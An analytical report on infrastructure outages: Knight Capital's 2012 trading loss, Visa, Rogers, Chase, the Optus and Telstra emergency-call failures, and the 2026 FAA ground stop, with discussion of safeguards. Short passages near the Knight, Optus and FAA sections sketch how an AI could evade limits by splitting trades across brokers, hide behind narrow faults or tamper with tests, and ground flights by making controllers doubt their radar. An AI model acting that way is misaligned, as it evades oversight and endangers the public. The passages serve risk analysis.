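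Other investors did feel some effects. The SEC found 75 stocks in which Knight made up more than 20% of trading and contributed to a price change of more than 5%. In 37 of these, Knight accounted for over half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. The most extreme example in City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* is Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares went from $3.50 to $14.76. At the top price, sellers gained at buyers' expense. Knight said the errant trades had hurt none of its customers, which could be true, since the people who got bad prices may have dealt through other brokers.

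The exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, where the price was at least 30% away from the day's opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012). Knight wanted to cancel many more. *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012), by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the SEC refused. Cancelling the trades would have moved the loss from Knight to people who had traded in good faith, some of whom might already have spent the proceeds.

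The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by a little over four points and quickly recovered, but Knight did not. Its shares fell 32% on the Wednesday and 63% on the Thursday, losing about three-quarters of their value in two days. Knight's trading loss was larger than its revenue for the previous quarter, $289 million. By the following July the company had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

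A sudden collapse at Knight could have done more harm to others. According to Better Markets, experts consulted by the Wall Street Journal thought regulators were more worried about Knight's loss of capital than they had been about the "flash crash" of May 2010, when about $1 trillion of share value briefly vanished. Christopher Nagy, a consultant, told Popper that large brokers would probably find another firm to handle their orders but that smaller ones might have trouble replacing Knight straight away, in which case its failure would have left them unable to trade too.

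### The market access rule and trading halts

Regulators had two defences in place in August 2012, one at the broker and one at the exchange. The SEC adopted the first, the *market access rule*, in November 2010, and it applied to Knight from July 2011. Under the rule, brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange must have controls that stop bad orders before they arrive.

| What the rule required | What Knight had |
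|---|---|
| Automatic blocks on orders that would take the firm past a set amount of capital | Limits for some trading groups, but no firm-wide limit that could block orders |
| Automatic blocks on erroneous or duplicate orders | Checks before orders reached the router, but no adequate check on what came out of it |
| Regular reviews of how well the controls worked | Reviews that did not consider a malfunction in the router |
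| A yearly statement by the chief executive that the controls complied | A statement that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* highlights one control that the SEC thought Knight should have had, which was to compare the orders entering the router with those leaving it. Because 212 orders went in and millions came out, even a very rough comparison would have revealed the problem.

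The rule had been in force for more than a year but did not prevent the failure. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that the firm complied. But they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one functioned, without asking what would happen if the router itself went wrong. Knight had also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check more broadly whether others could send bad orders.

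Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the agency's first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the main findings (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so other brokers probably learned more from the fall in Knight's share price.

Trading halts were the second defence, and they don't depend on the broker acting correctly. After the flash crash, the SEC introduced circuit breakers that pause trading in a single stock when its price moves sharply. The SEC said a pause gives other buyers and sellers time to appear and the market time to find a reasonable price. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said these circuit breakers had halted some stocks during the Knight episode and helped limit its impact (statement in *SEC*, 2012, published by the law firm CMS). She was defending her own agency's measures, but the S&P 500's quick recovery is consistent with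 what she said.

However, price changes trigger a halt, not the amount one firm is trading. In a heavily traded stock, Knight could build up a ruinous position while the price hardly moved, which is probably why the halts did more for the market than for Knight. The SEC has since replaced the original circuit breakers with price bands. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* describes a band of 5% for the largest companies and 10% for most others, based on price changes over the previous five minutes. The bands double at the opening and close of trading, so they would have been at their widest when Knight's fault began.

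### Visa in 2018: one payment in ten

On the afternoon of Friday 1 June 2018, some Visa card payments across Europe failed. Visa's network carries payment authorisation requests from shops to cardholders' banks and returns the banks' replies. The company had two data centres in the UK, either of which could handle all its European traffic. Computer Weekly's *Visa reveals 'rare' datacentre switch fault as root cause* summarises the company's explanation to MPs. Part of a network switch in the main data centre failed, and the backup switch did not take over because the failure was only partial. Visa then needed more than four hours to shut down the faulty system at that site so that the other site could handle the traffic.

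This was a hardware fault rather than a software fault, but it is useful here because Visa and the regulators published unusually good figures, and because either kind of fault looks the same to a shopper at a till.

During Visa's June outage, 5.2 million of 51.2 million transactions across Europe failed, or about 10%. In the UK, 2.4 million of 27.6 million failed, or just under 9%, according to BusinessWorld's *Visa says over 5 million payments affected by June outage*. About 35% of payments failed during the two worst periods, which lasted ten and fifty minutes, and about 7% failed during the rest of the outage.

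Reports differ on how long the failure lasted. The PSR, the UK's payments regulator, says around six hours, while Finextra's *Visa says 5.2m payments failed during 10 hour outage* gives ten. Both count from about 14:35. Visa had largely solved the problem by 20:15, roughly six hours later, but did not return to normal service at both data centres until 00:45.

Because only some payments failed, people could fall back on trying again. If each attempt had failed independently at the worst rate of 35%, two attempts in a row would have failed about 12% of the time and three about 4%. The odds were probably worse for some people. Finextra reports that the 2.4 million failed UK transactions involved 1.7 million cards, so some cards failed more than once.

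Some shops made the disruption worse by refusing all cards, including those that did not use Visa's network. The PSR blamed part of the disruption on poor communication. Visa's updates were late and irregular, and Visa did not tell banks and shops what to do. In a later summary, the PSR described the harm as lost sales for merchants and lost purchases for consumers. The Bank of England (2019) said the incident could also have affected confidence in the financial system. It used its legal powers to make Visa carry out an independent reviewer's recommendations.

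### Rogers in 2022: a telephone company takes payments down

Rogers is one of Canada's largest telephone and Internet companies. In July 2022 it was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to its core network, which carried both its mobile and fixed-line traffic. Early on 8 July, staff tidying up configuration files deleted a filter that limited how much routing information (directions for where to send data) reached the core routers. The routers received far more than they could process and crashed within minutes. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecoms regulator, found that a simple overload limit on those routers would have prevented the failure.

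Rogers had originally rated the upgrade as high risk, but the company's risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating as each phase went well. By the sixth phase, the rating was low enough for staff to skip laboratory testing and the higher levels of approval. The earlier successes were poor evidence about the risk of the sixth phase, which involved a different change.

More than 12 million Rogers customers lost service, including the business customers behind Interac, which Canadians use to make electronic payments and send each other money. People whose phones were with another company could therefore also find themselves unable to pay. This was an ordinary cascade, and Interac evidently had no second connection good enough to keep the service running. Global News reports that the outage also affected health care and police work, and Rogers customers could not make emergency calls. The 12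 million figure is the number of Rogers customers affected, not the number of failed payments, so it is not comparable with Visa's 5.2 million.

The outage lasted 26 hours, from 4:58 a.m. on 8 July until 7:00 a.m. the next day, with services returning gradually. Staff needed about 14 of those hours to find the cause. The network they used to manage the routers ran over the core that had failed, so they had to travel to the equipment. Their phones also relied on Rogers, so the company had to send them SIM cards from its competitors. Rogers had made several other changes during the same maintenance period, so it was harder to decide which one to undo. It has since built a separate management network and given its incident teams backup connections from other companies, and it decided to split the mobile and fixed-line cores so that one can keep working if the other fails.

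### JPMorgan Chase in November 2026

On Monday 16 November 2026, days after outages at Microsoft and in US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing transactions. A spokesman blamed a software bug in one of the bank's own systems and said it was not a cyberattack (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). Users also reported trouble at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank, and with Zelle, a service that large US banks share for sending money between individuals.

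Chase's problem seems to have caused most of this. Zelle's operator said its network was fully working, and U.S. Bank said its systems were not directly affected, though its customers might experience delays in Zelle payments involving other institutions. A transfer needs a working bank at each end. If a Bank of America customer sends $50 to a friend at Chase and it does not arrive, the customer may well report a fault at Bank of America or Zelle. User complaints may therefore be accurate about which payments failed, but counting them is a poor way to tell which companies had faults.

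Customers reported trouble withdrawing money and getting into their accounts, according to Mack, Casiano and Curto (2026) in *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage*. An earlier version of Bussewitz and Sweet's article carried a photograph of a woman in Texas trying and failing to use a Chase cash machine. Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions* says that customers kept access to their accounts and funds throughout, which can't have been true for all of them. It also says that transactions were back to normal by Monday evening.

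### How far cash and delayed settlement help

Cash works as a fallback if the shop accepts it and the shopper already has some or can withdraw it, which requires the bank's computers to be working. During the Visa failure, British shoppers could still use Visa debit cards at cash machines on the LINK network, because most UK withdrawals do not pass through Visa's system. The PSR noted that people may not have known this. At Chase, at least some cash machines failed along with the bank's other services.

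A second card helps when one bank fails, provided it comes from a different bank, but it may not help when a card network fails, since 97% of UK debit cards in 2017 carried the Visa brand. Cash is little help with online payments. When Barclays had an outage from 31 January to 2 February 2025, 56% of online payments failed, according to Payment Expert (2025), and the bank expected to pay £5–7.5 million in compensation for inconvenience and distress.

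Delayed settlement helps in a different way. A card payment has two steps. The shop gets authorisation at the till, and the banks settle later by moving the money between themselves. If settlement is late, the customer still has the groceries and the shop still has a promise of payment. The Bank of England's settlement system was down for about nine hours in 2014 after a configuration change exposed a design defect, according to an article on banking resilience by the accountancy body ICAEW. Banks can generally tolerate a delay like that if the money eventually arrives and they trust one another in the meantime. Authorisation can't wait in the same way, because a shop that doesn't know whether it will be paid tends to keep the goods rather than give credit to strangers.

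In the UK, 2.4 million transactions failed on the day of the Visa failure, but nobody seems to have measured the share of people with no other way to pay, which the formula for reach also requires. If it was 10%, people abandoned or put off about 240,000 purchases. Nearly all would have been things like a round of drinks or a train ticket. A few might have been medicine, or fuel for someone a long way from home, and those would account for most of any physical harm.

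All of this evidence comes from short failures. IBTimes UK's *A Terrifying Experience* reports that nine large UK banks and building societies had at least 158 IT failures and 803 hours of outages between January 2023 and February 2025. The article's figure of more than 33 days without access to money adds together the hours of all nine institutions. The average failure lasted about five hours, and the average institution was down for about half of one per cent of the time. Most people can manage for five hours with the cash and food they have. After a week, many would have run out of both, and shops would struggle to find change.

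Cash is also becoming a weaker fallback. MPs warned in a report that cash machines and bank branches were disappearing while customers came to rely on online services (FStech, *MPs call for regulatory action on FS IT failures*). According to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), the Bank of England holds that an outage at one firm does not necessarily threaten financial stability, but that an outage at a systemically important firm, or at several firms at once, could. That seems right, and simultaneous outages are the greater worry for cash, because people whose banks were all down would have to rely on notes already in circulation.

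### Faults that act and faults that stop

Knight's software made trades that nobody wanted, whereas the payment failures stopped people from paying for things. Disconnecting a system that is taking harmful actions prevents new harm, though Knight still had to deal with billions of dollars of unwanted shares afterwards. Disconnection doesn't help when the fault has already stopped a service. The two kinds of failure also need different safeguards. A capital limit would have saved Knight, but people whose Visa cards failed needed another way to pay, such as cash.

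The two failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. A shopper knows at once that a card has failed. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so no single trade would have looked odd to an exchange. Only the total was clearly wrong, and the controls at Knight that tracked the total could not block trades.

A trading halt prevents a faulty system from making more trades by stopping trading altogether. This is a good tradeoff in the stock market because hardly anyone is harmed by waiting a few minutes to buy a share. It is a much worse tradeoff for a service people need continuously, such as an emergency phone line.

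An AI agent with permission to trade could repeat Knight's loss by mistake, and a firm-wide limit outside its control would stop the trades whatever the reason for them. A deliberate attempt would be harder to contain because an AI trying to avoid limits, unlike Power Peg, could split its trades among several brokers. The market access rule sets thresholds for each customer at a broker and for the broker as a whole, so a modest amount of trading at each broker might not reach them.

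The Rogers failure involved both a harmful action and a loss of service. Deleting the filter caused some routers to send out a flood of data, which crashed the core routers and stopped the service. Rogers, much like Knight, lacked an automatic limit on what one part of a system could send to the next. Knight bore most of the loss from its missing limit itself, whereas the Rogers failure affected millions of customers who relied on the network for phone calls and payments, most of whom had no say in how it was configured.

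## Official inquiries into failed emergency calls

When the Rogers network failed in 2022, its customers could not call anyone, including an ambulance, so they soon knew something was wrong. Optus, Australia's second-largest telephone company, had a much narrower failure on 18 September 2025. In South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales, most calls from its mobile network to Triple Zero (000), the national emergency number, failed for about 14 hours. Ordinary calls still went through, and for most of that time Optus did not realise anything serious had happened.

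Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, an experienced executive, and published it that December. Manekar and Lahiri (2025), in *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade*, report its findings that 605 callers tried to reach Triple Zero, about 75% of the calls did not connect, and two of them ended in deaths.

### A precaution that cut off emergency calls

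Optus had asked Nokia, which runs much of its network, to upgrade the software on 18 firewalls (devices that filter traffic between parts of a network). The first 15 upgrades went well, according to Surfing Complexity's blog post about the review, *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025). The sixteenth was at the Regency Park exchange in South Australia.

Firewalls of this type can normally stay in service during an upgrade, and the six previous upgrades of the same type had been done without isolating the equipment. An Optus engineer had doubts and decided to isolate it this time as a precaution. Isolating the equipment is safe only if someone diverts the traffic first. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications association, published a detailed account of how this step was missed. Optus told Nokia to lock the exchange's gateway, which calls pass through, but did not clearly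 tell it to divert the traffic. Nokia then chose a written procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include a diversion, although a newer procedure existed. Three reviewers missed the omission. Nokia also rated the change as having "no impact", so it skipped a deeper engineering review.

As at Rogers, a run of uneventful upgrades was poor evidence about one that included a new step.

Schott counted at least ten mistakes and attributed them to carelessness and a lack of discipline. Surfing Complexity objects that this is hindsight. The engineer who locked the gateway was correctly following a procedure that three colleagues had checked, and the review never established why Nokia had chosen that procedure. The post goes too far when it says that none of the ten mistakes was a failure to follow a process, since some engineers did not attend the meetings where they were supposed to assess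 the work. But its main point is a good one. Telling engineers to take more care would not obviously have prevented the outage, because the decision to isolate the firewall was a precaution.

### Why ordinary calls hid the fault

Nokia locked the gateway at 12:17 a.m. Eastern time, and the first emergency call failed a minute later. Ordinary calls also failed, but only briefly, because phones registered again through other gateways. For emergency calls, however, a phone has to register afresh each time. When the gateway did not respond, the phone had to select another Optus gateway, another company's network or another kind of radio signal, and most phones did not find a working route.

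Information Age, published by the Australian Computer Society, reported a timeline that Optus gave to a Senate inquiry. In the first half hour, a Nokia engineer noticed that calls might be failing. An Optus engineer saw automated emails showing more failed calls than usual, but the emails did not identify them as emergency calls. Staff at the two companies discussed this in an online chat but took no further action. Nokia assumed the alert was a harmless effect of the upgrade work, when the upgrade was in fact causing calls to fail. Checks after the change showed the failure rate rising, but the staff who ran them did not notice.

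Optus monitored Triple Zero calls, but only as a national total, so a failure in a few states barely affected the figure. Telstra, the telephone company that answers Triple Zero calls for the whole country, had the same difficulty. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra answers about 32,000 such calls a day. At that rate, it would have expected roughly 19,000 during the outage. The 455 callers who failed to get through amount to about 2.4% of that, which Telstra said was within normal variation.

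Customers noticed the failure before either company did. From 10:13 a.m., at least five of them told an Optus call centre in Manila that they could not reach Triple Zero. The staff followed a script about whether the caller was in immediate danger, and did not pass the reports on. One customer asked for advice about buying a new phone. The problem must have looked like a faulty handset to each caller, and only someone who saw the reports together would have had much reason to suspect the network.

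The South Australian ambulance service started ringing Optus at about 1:15 p.m. Optus said it knew of no outage, but this time it made test calls. It declared a major incident at 1:51 p.m., and Nokia unlocked the gateway at 2:31 p.m. Optus had taken more than 13 hours to recognise the problem, and fixing it took another 40 minutes. If Optus had responded to the first customer's report as quickly as it responded to the ambulance service, calls would have been working again by about 11:30 a.m., three hours earlier.

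Emergency calls might have kept failing for at least another ten hours if nobody had complained. Nokia had locked the gateway a day before the firewall upgrade, which it planned to do after midnight on 19 September.

Test calls right after the change would probably have exposed the fault. About a quarter of callers still got through, so a single test could have succeeded by luck. But if calls from different phones failed independently, three tests would all have succeeded less than 2% of the time.

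### Camp-on, the fallback that mostly failed

Australian phones are supposed to have an emergency fallback called *camp-on*. If a phone cannot make an emergency call through its own network, it should switch to any other network in range, even though the caller is not a customer there. For an Optus customer, that means Telstra or TPG, the other two national mobile networks.

On 18 September, 84 of the 605 callers reached Triple Zero by a different route within Optus. Of the other 521, only 66, or about one in eight, got through when their phones connected to another carrier's network (known as camping on).

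Camp-on is simplest when a phone's own network has disappeared, since that is a clear signal to look for another. Here the Optus network was still present and working for everything else, so the only signal was a lack of response, which took time to detect. Laboratory tests found that when an Apple phone received a rejection within ten seconds, it usually tried a second address and often succeeded. When it received nothing for 10 to 12 seconds, it began to search for a 3G network, but Australia's telephone companies had already shut those down. Some phones then connected through another company after 40 to 60 seconds, and others never did. Samsung phones often tried several methods at once, but their successful calls frequently took just as long.

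Schott suspected that many callers hung up before their calls connected. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* quotes the review's remark that people in an emergency are unlikely to wait that long when they hear only silence. This seems plausible, and it would help to explain why, as Information Age reports, some phones of a given model got through while others of the same model did not. But there may be other explanations, and Schott called the failure of camp-on "puzzling" and asked the industry to investigate it urgently.

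An Optus setting may have made matters worse. A timer controls how long a phone keeps trying to connect an emergency call before it tries something else. Other Australian networks set it to between 150 and 600 seconds, but Optus had cut its own from 600 to 10. It did this to help owners of Google's Pixel 6A, which could not reach Triple Zero again after a failed call when running an older version of Android. Like the decision to isolate the firewall, this was a safety measure. The review found that the timer was the only significant difference between how Optus and other networks handled emergency calls, and Optus has since restored the old value. The evidence that the timer made matters worse is fairly weak, however, because the other networks did not have the same fault that day, and nobody knows how many of their customers' phones would have camped on to another network if they had.

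### Counting the calls and the deaths

The first estimate was 10 failed calls. By 7:50 that evening it was 100, and overnight it rose to 624. Optus later announced 631, then reduced this to 455 after finding that some of the callers had got through. The early numbers were low because Nokia's records showed no failed emergency calls. The calls had never reached the part of the network that creates those records, so engineers had to devise another way to find them.

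This delayed help for the callers. Australian telephone companies have to check on people whose emergency calls fail. Optus began these welfare checks at 8:34 p.m., six hours after service returned, and heard of the first death nine minutes later. Overnight it identified 524 callers, but it did not start checking on them until after noon the next day. The Department of Infrastructure's *DITRDCSA Opening Statement* says that Optus told the department on the afternoon of the outage that up to 10 calls might have been affected, and that the department learned the full extent about a day later.

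Early reports linked four deaths to the outage, and the department's statement mentions three. By December 2025 police had told Optus that they linked only two deaths to the failed calls. The count fell mainly because of police findings. One of the original four was a baby in South Australia. Michael West Media's *Optus outage unlikely to have cost baby’s life* quotes the state's police, who said that when the first call failed, the caller immediately got through on another mobile phone in the house. Their preliminary view was that any delay to the ambulance had not caused the child's death.

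Police described the case of a 68-year-old woman in Adelaide as "more complex". The Nightly's *Optus outage* reports that she was at home alone with chest pains and contacted her husband, who could not get through to Triple Zero. The other two people were men in Perth, aged 74 and 49.

Nobody has established that a working line would have saved any of them. Police connect the two remaining deaths with failed calls, which is weaker than saying the failure caused them. Coroners were still investigating in September 2026, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*.

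### One death for every 228 failed calls

Two deaths among 455 failed calls is a rate of about one in 228. There are several reasons not to apply this rate to other outages.

The Optus rate is imprecise because it rests on only two deaths. Even if every failed emergency call carried the same risk, two deaths in 455 calls would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.6% (a 95% confidence interval), a 30-fold range. A coroner could also halve the rate by finding that the outage did not contribute to one of the deaths.

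The rate also includes people who would have died anyway. What an outage costs in lives is closer to this:

**deaths caused = failed calls × (risk of death if the call fails − risk of death if it connects)**

The Optus figures give a rough estimate of the first risk but no information about the second. Suppose, for illustration, that both people had a condition that kills everyone who doesn't get an ambulance and 90% of those who do. The outage would then have caused an expected 0.2 deaths. If prompt treatment would almost certainly have saved them, the expected number would be close to two.

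Callers also differ from one outage to another. Some are reporting a burglary that is already over, and some have a second phone in the next room. A failure on a weekday morning in a city affects a different mix of people than one at night in a remote area, where the next phone may be an hour's drive away. The death count leaves out anyone who survived with worse injuries because help came late.

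The 2025 death rate could be badly misleading if applied to other outages. During a larger, nationwide Optus outage on 8 November 2023, 2,145 people could not reach Triple Zero, according to the Australian telecommunications regulator (ACMA, 2024). At the 2025 rate, about nine of them would have died. No inquiry seems to have found close to that many deaths, although Optus also failed to carry out 369 of the welfare checks that might have revealed them.

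### Two failures that were hard to miss

The 2023 outage followed a software upgrade that went wrong. It cut off about 10 million Optus customers and disrupted banks, hospitals and public transport. Information Age reports that ACMA later found a network problem had stopped most mobile devices from camping on to other networks, although people at first thought that only landlines had lost access to Triple Zero. The fallback had therefore already failed on a large scale two years before the 2025 outage. But a list of past incidents released by the Department of Infrastructure includes one outage in which most Triple Zero calls did camp on.

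As in 2025, the first count was much too low. Optus initially reported 228 failed calls, and iTnews' *Optus finds 2697 Triple Zero calls failed in mobile outage* describes how the total rose to at least 2,697. (ACMA's lower figure counts people, some of whom presumably called more than once.)

Telstra had a nationwide outage on 8 July 2026. The Nationals, an Australian political party that was using the outage to attack the government, summarised the company's Senate evidence in a press release. According to the release, the fault affected about 45% of calls and data at its worst. It disrupted trains in two states and payment terminals at as many as 80,000 businesses, and 604 Triple Zero calls encountered an error. Telstra had received warnings about a timing-related software problem. An independent review later found that Telstra had failed to prioritise the systems behind the outage (SBS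 News, *Independent review finds Telstra failed to prioritise systems behind major network outage*, 2026).

| | Optus, November 2023 | Optus, September 2025 | Telstra, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | A software upgrade went wrong | Engineers locked a gateway without diverting its traffic | Apparently a timing-related software fault |
| **Other services** | About 10 million customers lost phone or internet service | Ordinary calls kept working | Up to about 45% of calls and data affected |
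| **Emergency calls** | 2,145 people could not get through | 455 of 605 callers could not get through | 604 calls met an error |
| **Detection** | Customers could hardly miss it | Took Optus more than 13 hours | Customers could hardly miss it |
| **Known harm** | Unclear, partly because of the missed welfare checks | Police link two deaths; coroners are investigating | One reported death, disputed |

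The disputed death was in South Australia. SBS News' *Telstra says no 'active outage' in area where person died* (2026) reports the company's position two days after the outage.

The 2025 Optus fault and the Telstra outage affected almost the same number of emergency callers, even though the Telstra outage stopped trains and most customers did not notice the Optus fault. The two counts are not quite comparable, because some of Telstra's 604 calls may have eventually connected. Still, the size of an outage, as news reports usually describe it, is evidently a poor guide to how many emergency calls it blocks. A narrow fault can block as many calls as a broad one if it lasts longer, and narrow faults tend to last longer because fewer people notice them.

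### What the regulator and the Senate did in 2026

In July 2026 ACMA took Optus to court over the 2025 outage. ACMA (2026) alleges that the company breached its duties on 1,005 occasions. Each breach carries a maximum penalty of A$250,000, so the total could in theory reach about A$251 million, though the court may order less. By comparison, Optus companies paid about A$12 million over the 2023 outage.

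A Senate committee finished its own inquiry in September. It examined eight failures since 2018 and made 11 recommendations, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands* (2026). The most prominent was to give a new public body the job of answering Triple Zero calls. This would not have prevented the 2025 outage, because Telstra's answering service was working normally and the failed calls never reached it, though there may be other good reasons for the change.

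The committee also wanted telephone companies to carry ordinary calls and texts for each other's customers when a customer's own network is down. Labor senators opposed this, and Coalition senators wanted to wait for another inquiry to finish. Sharing networks this way would be valuable in an outage like the one in 2023, if phones switched. It is less clear that it would have helped in 2025, when phones were already allowed to use other networks for emergency calls and most failed to do so.

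Another recommendation, a way to text Triple Zero, looks more promising for this kind of fault because a text need not follow the same route as a voice call. The Department of Infrastructure says the Triple Zero Custodian, the official who oversees the system, is already testing one. Optus argues in its *Submission to Triple Zero Custodian* (2026) that phone manufacturers should share legal responsibility for emergency calls, about 78% of which now come from mobiles. Optus would benefit from sharing the blame, but the laboratory tests suggest that how phones behave does matter.

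Schott recommended that customers test whether their phones can reach Triple Zero. Surfing Complexity points out that this conflicts with a rule that requires companies to minimise calls that are not genuine. Telephone companies could detect a regional failure with far fewer calls by scheduling test calls from a few phones in each state.

### Why small faults can kill here

Visa's failure in 2018 is not known to have caused any deaths, although it stopped 2.4 million payments in the UK alone, over 5,000 times the number of emergency calls that failed at Optus. The difference in outcome comes mostly from the harm per user, the last factor in the formula for reach. Many people who ring for an ambulance are already in danger, unlike most people who are trying to pay for something, so a fault that only blocks the call can be fatal.

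Someone whose card fails can try again later, but a person in cardiac arrest has only minutes, so even a quick repair can come too late. If Optus had fixed the fault within an hour, it would have spared most of the 455 callers, but not anyone who needed an ambulance in that hour.

Whether callers had a fallback depended heavily on luck. The family with the baby had a second phone to hand that worked. Simone Porcaro, an Adelaide woman whose husband was drifting in and out of consciousness, called twice without success, according to SBS News' *Simone was a loyal Optus customer. Then her husband needed an ambulance*. The article describes her as lucky to have been with her young daughter. Many callers could have used a neighbour's phone on another network, but they had to realise that their own network was at fault, and Optus could not warn them about a failure it had not noticed.

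The smallest faults may be the hardest to find, because a fault in one model of phone does not show up as an outage until somebody with that phone needs help. On 24 September 2025, six days after the Optus outage began, an 85-year-old woman died in the Blue Mountains in an incident that Information Age links to a Samsung phone's failure to call Triple Zero on the TPG network. TPG's chief executive told the Senate that the company learned of the possible death only months later.

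An AI agent that manages a telephone network could repeat the Optus mistake by choosing the wrong procedure, as Nokia's engineers did. A narrow fault like this would also help a misbehaving AI avoid attention, because it would give its operators much less warning than a national outage. Regular test calls would catch accidental or deliberate faults, but only if the AI could not change the tests or their results.

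## Incident reports from air traffic control and shared online services, 2025 and 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, radar feeds and radio links to aircraft became unreliable across much of the United States. Air traffic controllers noticed the problem quickly, whereas Optus took more than 13 hours to notice that emergency calls were failing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and let them resume at 8:15 p.m. According to ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026), it was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

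### The flood from El Dorado

The contractor L3Harris has operated the FAA's telecommunications network since 2002 and is moving it from copper telephone lines to fibre. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) summarises what the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress about the upgrade of one site, a remote radio station in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris tried to install a new device there on 21 October, failed, and tried again on 13 November. The device would not configure itself properly because the fibre line it was connecting to had a fault that the technician did not know about. The technician forced the installation through, which set off what Bedford called "a firestorm" of signals on a backup copper line.

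The signals spread through the network at about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). An ordinary web server could handle that many, 200 to 250 a second, so the network's age probably mattered more than the number of attempts. The signals disrupted radar and communications at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which guide aircraft between airports. They also reached several of the facilities that guide aircraft near airports, so reports of 17 facilities in total are slightly too low.

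The network stabilized when L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, which was also sending far too much. The FAA then switched off the broadcast function on the routers where the trouble began and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. A broadcast goes to every device on a network. If two devices keep passing on each other's broadcasts, the messages can multiply until nothing else gets through. In the Rogers failure of 2022, a small configuration job also released more traffic than the rest of the network could handle.

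### Whose fault the flood was

In the latest official finding, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and created a "loop of data". He also blamed inadequate monitoring of the network. A day earlier, Bedford had emphasised the faulty fibre line. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that he gave "bad installation" as the preliminary root cause. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says a recent switch from copper to fibre made worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the manufacturer, Juniper, says the device was not a router and worked as configured, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

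These accounts may be compatible. The bad line could have stopped the device from configuring itself, and forcing the installation could have left it with the wrong settings. Another type of router could then have reacted in a way that multiplied the messages. The disagreement is about responsibility. L3Harris has asked the manufacturer for a software change, which suggests it thinks the settings were not the whole problem, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise's statement is what one would expect if the settings were wrong.

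Everyone giving these explanations has a stake in them. L3Harris has a contract to protect, and Duffy is asking Congress for $50 billion for air traffic control, up from $30 billion a few days before the ground stop. Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* describes Duffy's testimony as what investigators had found so far, so the explanation could still change. Duffy's department has asked its Inspector General to investigate L3Harris, including for possible misrepresentations about testing, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). L3Harris says it welcomes the investigation and denies that it failed to hand over test logs.

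The flood started with work to replace the FAA's old network, which could not absorb it. The FAA's first statement was therefore only half right in blaming the old network and not the modernisation programme. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris had by then completed more than 70% of the move to fibre. L3Harris says thousands of sites and connections had changed over largely without interruption. Rogers and Nokia had also completed a run of successful upgrades before the one that failed. L3Harris had a more specific warning than either, because its first attempt at El Dorado had failed three weeks earlier.

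### How a ground stop keeps aircraft safe

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all of them landed safely. The FAA says that some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, so controllers could still talk to aircraft and track them. This fits the safe landings better than NPR's account, which says the flood caused a complete shutdown.

Halting departures reduced the number of aircraft that controllers had to handle with the equipment that still worked. As an illustration, if the remaining flight times of the 3,500 aircraft were spread evenly between zero and three hours, half would have landed within 90 minutes of the halt and the rest within three hours. If departures had continued as usual, new aircraft would have replaced almost all of those that landed, and controllers would have had to manage nearly 3,500 aircraft with unreliable radar and radio for nearly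 five hours.

It is hard to say how many accidents the stop prevented, if any. The safe landings show that the remaining equipment could safely handle a shrinking number of aircraft, but they are little evidence of whether it could have handled the usual number. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, a page of questions and answers, describes the decision as made "out of an abundance of caution". That seems sensible, because an unnecessary ground stop wastes a great deal of time and money, but a collision could kill hundreds of people.

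Like a trading halt, a ground stop works only if the system has some state in which waiting does little harm. The FAA could stop takeoffs because aircraft can wait at the gate, but it had to keep helping those already in the air. It also let life-saving, law enforcement and military flights continue, since delaying some of them would have been dangerous.

In terms of the formula for reach, the FAA accepted a small harm to a very large number of people to avoid a small chance of a terrible one. The same caution makes it fairly easy to ground a country's flights. A misbehaving AI could do so without controlling any aircraft. If it made controllers doubt their radar and radio, they would rightly stop the flights themselves. The result would probably be nationwide delays and few deaths, provided that controllers noticed the problem and could still contact aircraft in the air.

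### What the delay cost

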